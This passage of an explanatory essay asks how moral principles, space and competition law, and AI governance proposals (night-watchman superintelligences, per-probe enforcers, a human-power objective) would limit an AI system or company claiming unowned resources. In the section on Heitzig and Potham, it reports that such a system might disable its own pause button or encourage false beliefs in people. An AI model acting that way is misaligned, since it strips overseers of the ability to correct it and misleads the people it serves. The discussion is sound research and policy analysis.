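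The town that scrapped its panels for the company's cheap electricity is in a similar position. Even if the company always charges a fair price and no resident suffers a loss that would count under the other theories, the residents may hesitate to oppose a supplier that could refuse to renew their contract. Pettit counts some refusals as interference, and one of his examples is a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine.

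The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer challenged this view with the example of a gentle giant, who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but would hate to do so and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's existence doesn't make the neighbours less free, because their freedom depends on how likely he is to interfere. A developer might similarly argue that a system trained to respect boundaries doesn't threaten anyone's freedom. Pettit would answer that the neighbours still live by the giant's permission. One can accept Kramer's point about freedom and still worry about the company, since the residents cannot verify its intentions and have no remedy if those intentions change.

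Pettit's principle is the only one here under which accumulated power is objectionable in itself, whether or not it deprives anyone of land, welfare or a fair share. The holdings need not be large, since the owner of a single waterhole might dominate everyone nearby.

### Applying the conditions to the plain

Suppose the AI system in the earlier growth example came to hold 90% of the world's resources without harming anyone. The table shows how each condition applies to that case and to the claim on the whole plain.

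| Condition | When it permits the claim on the whole plain | Whether it would stop the holder of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Locke's proviso, read strictly | Only if nobody else could use the land | Yes, if others could have used what it took |
| Nozick's proviso | If residents end up no worse off than under common use, counting compensation | No |
| Joint ownership | If the group approves | Only if it lacked approval |
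| Equal shares of value | If the company pays the competitive rent | No, as long as it pays |
| Equal opportunity for well-being | If everyone else can still acquire an equally advantageous share | Yes, if it took more than its share, but probably not if it grew from a fair start |
| Sufficiency | If everyone still has enough for a decent life | No |
| Non-domination | If the company gains no unchecked power over the town | Yes, unless others can effectively check its power |

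The facts that decide the last row can change after the claim. A town with its own panels, a rival supplier and a court that can enforce contracts against the company may have little to fear from the company's ownership of the plain. If the panels wear out, the rival goes bankrupt and the company becomes too important for the court to punish, the same holding becomes a source of domination, even if the company never takes more land.

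## What legal rules and AI proposals would limit such claims?

A court can restrain the power company only if a law gives it grounds. Nearly all land on Earth lies within a country's borders, so a government can usually decide who builds on an empty plain and can tax whoever does. Outer space has no government, and the law there has to deal directly with things nobody owns.

### Present law

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, printed in full in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Under Article II, no country can acquire any part of space by claiming sovereignty over it, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way.

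Suppose the solar plain were on the Moon. No country could make it part of its territory, however long its machines had worked there. The company would still own its panels, because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty leaves the ownership of objects in space unchanged. It would need its own government's authorization and continuing supervision, and that government would have to consult other countries before any project that might seriously interfere with their activities. Other countries would keep a right of access to every area. The treaty sets no numerical limit on how much of the plain the panels may cover, but a country could argue that covering all of it breaks the duty to use space for the benefit of all countries or the duty to show "due regard" for their interests.

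American law is more generous about extracted materials. A 2015 statute, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, allows a US citizen who recovers a space resource commercially to own, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. The provision does not limit the amount or set any condition about what remains for others.

An article in The Space Review argues that this conflicts with the treaty. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so on this reading a company can't appropriate what its government can't. Defenders of such laws often reply that nobody owns the high seas, but fishing crews still own their catch. Another article in The Space Review points out that the statute defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space". That could include the ground itself, which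 the fishing analogy would not cover.

Countries have not agreed on stricter rules. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified it by 2020, according to a US presidential order that year that also rejected the view of space as a global commons. The committee has since set up a working group to draft principles on space resources, but recommended principles would not be legally binding.

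Orbits are the closest real case to the solar plain, because some get almost continuous sunlight. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses commercial radio use, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company described the project as a "first step" towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that about 17,000 satellites operate today.

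The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the approval includes them. The company must have one satellite operating by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses a deadline, it loses the authorization, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). In *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, Marcia Smith (2026) explains that the FCC sets deadlines to prevent one company from holding frequencies it isn't using when others want them. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency through which countries coordinate frequencies and orbits, also sets deployment milestones.

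Deadlines like these resemble Locke's rule that anyone may take a field whose crop its owner lets rot. They stop a company from holding what it doesn't use, but not from using everything. On the plain, they would take land from a slow builder but let an AI system keep all 90 units if it could build on them in time. They also reward speed, which is the advantage such a system is most likely to have.

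The FCC's approval covers only certain radio links, mainly for backup and emergencies, and SpaceX must file a further debris plan before it uses orbits above 600 kilometres. The FCC treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, and it rejected objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The main conditions concern timing, interference and debris, and they do not limit the share of these orbits that one company may fill. Smith reports that nine companies have plans for orbital data centres, so SpaceX may have rivals, but so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application.

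Competition law covers new markets, the other kind of unclaimed resource. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids companies from monopolizing a market, but the courts don't apply it to a company that grew large through a better product or good business judgment. European Union law likewise forbids abusing a dominant position but not holding one. The power company may therefore win every customer in the region with cheap electricity, but it may not sell below cost to ruin a rival and then raise its prices. Regulators can also block mergers, but that power doesn't apply to a company that grows by claiming empty land.

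### A guaranteed minimum

Dalrymple's night watchman would add a guarantee that no government now offers everyone. In his 2022 description, which *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* reproduces, the system scores the world by its worst-off citizen. One can write the score as:

Score = lowest value, over all citizens i, of min(Bᵢ, Rᵢ)

Bᵢ is zero if nobody has violated citizen i's boundary and negative otherwise. Rᵢ is zero if the citizen has at least a baseline level of access to natural resources, and becomes more negative as the shortfall grows. Dalrymple didn't specify how to weigh a violation against a shortfall. The simplest choice is to take the lower of Bᵢ and Rᵢ.

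If the watchman reserves enough of the solar plain to bring the town up to the baseline and lets the company claim the rest, the company's share depends on how high the baseline is.

| Baseline for the whole town | Land reserved for the town | Land the company can claim | Company's share of all 110 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 0 | 90 | 91% |
| 20 units | 10 | 80 | 82% |
| 55 units | 45 | 45 | 50% |

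A baseline high enough to limit the company to half would be the same as an equal share. A lower baseline would leave the company dominant, but would keep the town from falling below the minimum.

If the town later doubles in size, its baseline rises from 20 units to 40, and by then the company may have built on the land the newcomers need. Taking that land back could violate the boundaries of the company's owners, so the watchman would have to weigh their loss against the newcomers' shortfall. Reserving land early avoids this conflict but requires a forecast of the town's growth. Someone must also decide whether electricity that the company sells counts as access, because if it does, a town that depends entirely on the company meets the baseline.

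The formula has two more weaknesses. It counts only the lowest value, so if one citizen were in a very bad condition that the watchman couldn't improve, it would miss any loss that left other citizens better off than that one. A designer could fix this by comparing the second-worst-off citizen whenever the worst-off is equally badly off in both cases, then the third, and so on. The other weakness is harder to fix. Dalrymple allowed that the citizens might include AI systems, so if each copy of the company's system had a baseline of a hundredth of a unit, 9,000 copies would be entitled to the whole plain.

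The main objection is that guaranteeing a baseline for the poorest does not restrain the richest. Dalrymple could answer that his watchman also prevents war, even when everyone has a powerful AI system, so the company could not turn its 100 units into an army. That would rule out the most frightening use of a large share, but the company could still set hard terms for anything above the baseline. Dalrymple also acknowledged that a single failure of the watchman's robustness would be fatal to the whole arrangement.

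### Stopping claims that come too early

A guaranteed minimum lets a claim stand as long as nobody falls below it. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes a "night-watchman" artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would block some claims outright, including some that other parties had agreed to. He developed the idea independently of Dalrymple and published it in July 2025 in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. A leading group of countries, perhaps including the United States and China, would build the system to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences. It would leave ordinary crime to national governments.

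The night watchman would also prevent premature claims to space. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England traded all its parts of Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks people today should regard the treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for later generations and didn't know how much they were giving up. By the same reasoning, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop the probes.

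A boundary constraint that recognizes any consent would accept Singapore's purchase. Neyman's rule also requires that the people who consented could speak for everyone affected and understood what they were selling. Suppose the town council gives up any future claim to the plain in return for ten years of cheap electricity, before anyone knows what the plain will be worth. Neyman wrote his rule for space, and his watchman would ignore something as small as a single plain. But a local authority that applied the same principle would refuse to recognize the deal and would stop the company from building.

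The authority would then need a way to release the land eventually, but Neyman has no detailed account of how people should "unlock" parts of space over time. A commenter on his post explained why this is hard. What people get from a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, and today countries can ultimately go to war. If the watchman bans war, something else has to happen when talks break down. On Earth, everyone could keep their present property, but there is no equally obvious fallback for resources that nobody owns.

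A negotiation between the town and the company over the plain's 90 units shows the size of the problem. Suppose each side receives what it would get without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. In a free race, the faster company would get 80 units and the town 4, and they would waste the other 6 on duplicate roads and fences.

| If the talks fail | Company's fallback | Town's fallback | Company gets | Town gets |
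|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may build | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Whoever builds first keeps the land | 80 | 4 | 83 | 7 |
| The company's 100 owners and 900 other people get equal shares | 9 | 81 | 9 | 81 |

Compared with a race, freezing all claims until everyone agrees moves 38 units from the company to the town, so a freeze is less neutral than it looks. Critch valued boundaries because they protect each side's fallback during a dispute. An empty plain has no such boundary, so whoever writes the watchman's rules has to choose the fallback, and that choice determines most of the division in advance.

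The commenter added that a major power might reject the whole system if the chosen fallback left it worse off than it expected to be without a watchman. If peace were valuable enough, the powers might still compromise, but they would have to resolve questions that Neyman hoped to leave until people were wiser and had better advice.

Another commenter thought the rule unnecessary because later powers would ignore an absurd claim. Spain and Portugal divided much of the world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and other countries almost entirely ignored it. This is a reasonable point about claims on paper, but it is less reassuring when the claimant's machines have already arrived and can defend themselves.

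### An enforcer on every probe

Distance also makes limits hard to enforce. If settlers in one galaxy seize another, their neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then strengthen their own defences instead of punishing anyone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry its own superintelligent enforcer. The idea comes from a space governance supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*.

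Each enforcer would keep a decisive advantage over the colony its probe founded. It would monitor heavy industry and the construction of new superintelligences, and would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of the enforcer. It would forbid the colony from seizing others' property, risking the destruction of the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves. They could ask the enforcers to guarantee contracts between distant stars, and voters across the settled systems could add new prohibitions.

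The proposal includes rules against racing. If people may keep whatever they reach first, they might burn much of what they find to send probes faster. Such a race could also favour settlers who value nothing except acquiring more. On the plain, if the land would earn $90,000 and the first to arrive got all of it, two equally matched builders could together spend close to $90,000 trying to be first. An anti-racing rule would save that money, whereas a deadline like the FCC's could increase the waste.

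If every construction crew on the plain carried such an enforcer, no crew could seize the town's plots or build before an agreed date. But the enforcer protects property rights that someone else has assigned, so it would also enforce agreed rules that gave all 90 units to the company. Forethought leaves open how to combine voting, markets and AI advice to divide the resources, and describes the enforcer as a platform on which different systems of government could run.

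Forethought admits lock-in as the first drawback. A code that covers too much or that people can't easily change could block moral progress for a very long time, but if it covers too little or is too easy to change, someone will find a way around it. Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have thought carefully about the rules, and possibly switching off the enforcers once the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies for good. It also argues that the alternatives, such as one wise AI system that decides everything, would lock in more.

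The other admitted danger is a shared flaw, because a bug in one enforcer would be in every copy. Using several designs makes it less likely that every enforcer fails but more likely that some do. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, then using a single design leaves a 1% chance that every enforcer fails. With ten designs, that chance is negligible, but the chance that at least one design fails is almost 10%.

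Whether one design or several would be safer depends on the harm. If a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, as some speculative physics suggests, even one failure might be too many. If a colony only grabs empty land, its neighbours' enforcers may be able to contain the damage, at least until the colony reaches them. Several designs therefore look better than one for the problem of unclaimed resources.

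The enforcers would also need extensive surveillance. Forethought thinks no government today deserves such power, since a government could also use a tool for finding terrorists to find dissidents. It expects provably secure AI systems with narrow powers to become possible, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they don't.

### Increasing what people can do

None of these enforcers measures what an unclaimed resource would enable people to do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an AI system whose only objective is to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. The system has no other task, such as generating electricity, and it doesn't guess which goals people actually hold.

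A goal here is an event that a person might want, such as having a lit house tonight. For each goal g, the system estimates V(g), the probability that the person would bring it about if they tried. The estimate allows for mistakes, limited information and other people's behaviour. The person's power is then:

X = sum over all possible goals g of V(g)^ζ

Power = log₂ X

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles. If ζ is 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2 and a power of 1 bit. A person who can pursue four goals, each with only a 50% chance of success, has an X of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and a power of 0 bits.

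The system combines everyone's power at a given moment as follows:

Score = −(sum over all people of X^−ξ)^η

Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and η slightly above 1, so someone who already has at least one bit can't gain enough to make up for another person's loss of their last free choice between two options. The system adds up the scores over time, discounting later ones. "Softly" maximizing the total means choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best one, in case the formula leaves out something important.

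We can apply this to the plain by treating the town and the company's owners as one person each and supposing that each side's X equals the units of capacity it controls. Setting η to 1 doesn't change the ranking.

| What happens to the plain | Town's X | Owners' X | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 10 | 10 | −0.200 |
| The owners get all of it | 10 | 100 | −0.110 |
| The owners get all of it and the town loses its grazing | 9 | 100 | −0.121 |
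| The two sides share it equally | 55 | 55 | −0.036 |
| The AI system keeps it and nobody else benefits | 10 | 10 | −0.200 |

An equal division is best. Heitzig and Potham expect this result unless power rises much faster than resources, in which case concentrating resources could score higher. But if a system could only leave the plain empty or give it all to the owners, it would give it to the owners, even if the town lost a little.

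An attainable-utility penalty would instead measure changes in what the company's AI system could achieve. The original version compares acting with doing nothing, so it barely penalizes a claim that the system could also make later. The human-power objective has no such baseline. It counts the loss of land that the town would need in twenty years, provided the system's model predicts that need. At one step per year, the discount factor of 0.99 that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment would give a loss twenty years away 82% of the weight of an immediate one.

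The objective also gives the system a reason to make binding promises. In the model, people plan for the worst action the system hasn't publicly ruled out. If the system commits to supplying electricity every winter, residents can plan around the supply and achieve more. Such a promise would help with Pettit's worry about living at someone else's mercy, as long as the system can't break it.

The table's last row shows the formula's weakness. Keeping the plain for itself doesn't raise the system's score, but it doesn't lower it either if nobody could have used the land. The formula has no term for the system's own power, so the robot with the boxes of switches could end up more powerful than the person it served. Heitzig and Potham also found that a system that considers itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, and that it might encourage false beliefs about other people if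 those beliefs helped everyone cooperate. A penalty on the system's own abilities would at least target the pause button problem.

Their reply is that these things happen only when they increase people's total power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This offers little comfort because the system estimates the total with its own model, and they warn that errors in the model could lead to "wishful thinking". Their more practical suggestion is to make the system assume a small chance that it will malfunction or turn hostile. It would then have a reason to reduce people's dependence on it, for example by handing over the power stations while it still works properly.

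There is little experimental evidence so far. In all five training runs in a small gridworld, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that one person could pass. Nobody in the gridworld competed for resources. The predictions about equal division come from theoretical analysis. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing with real people and larger groups.

### Measurement and enforcement

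The proposals need very different information, and they place enforcement in different hands.

| Rule | What someone must measure | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Permits, deadlines, interference and conduct in markets | National governments and courts |
| Dalrymple's night watchman | Violations of each citizen's boundary and each citizen's access to resources | One very powerful AI system |
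| Neyman's rule on space | Whether those who agreed to a claim could speak for others and knew its value | One very powerful AI system that the major powers authorize |
| Forethought's enforcers | Launches, heavy industry and computing in every settled star system | An AI system in each colony, under rules that voters can change |
| Human-power objective | What each person could achieve, and how people make decisions | The system's developers, by building it in |
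| Attainable-utility penalty | What the AI system itself could achieve | The system's developers, by building it in |

An enforcer that can stop anyone else from gaining decisive power must already have that power itself. Neyman would consider letting his watchman earn resources in the world economy to keep improving itself, which would make it compete for the same land and energy. His proposed protections include a public agreement on the watchman's duties, strong evidence that its builders followed the agreement, and a procedure for changing or retiring it. He also suggests that an American and a Chinese system could watch each other, but leaves open what would happen if they disagreed. One commenter preferred giving several watchmen separate territories, so that people could move away from a bad one.

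Rules that developers build into an AI system don't require a ruler, but a company that wants to sell electricity has little reason to adopt an objective that might give half the plain to its neighbours. A government could require such an objective, but inspectors would then have to check a computer's estimate of what thousands of people could achieve under different circumstances. That is far harder than counting satellites or measuring the land a company has covered with solar panels.
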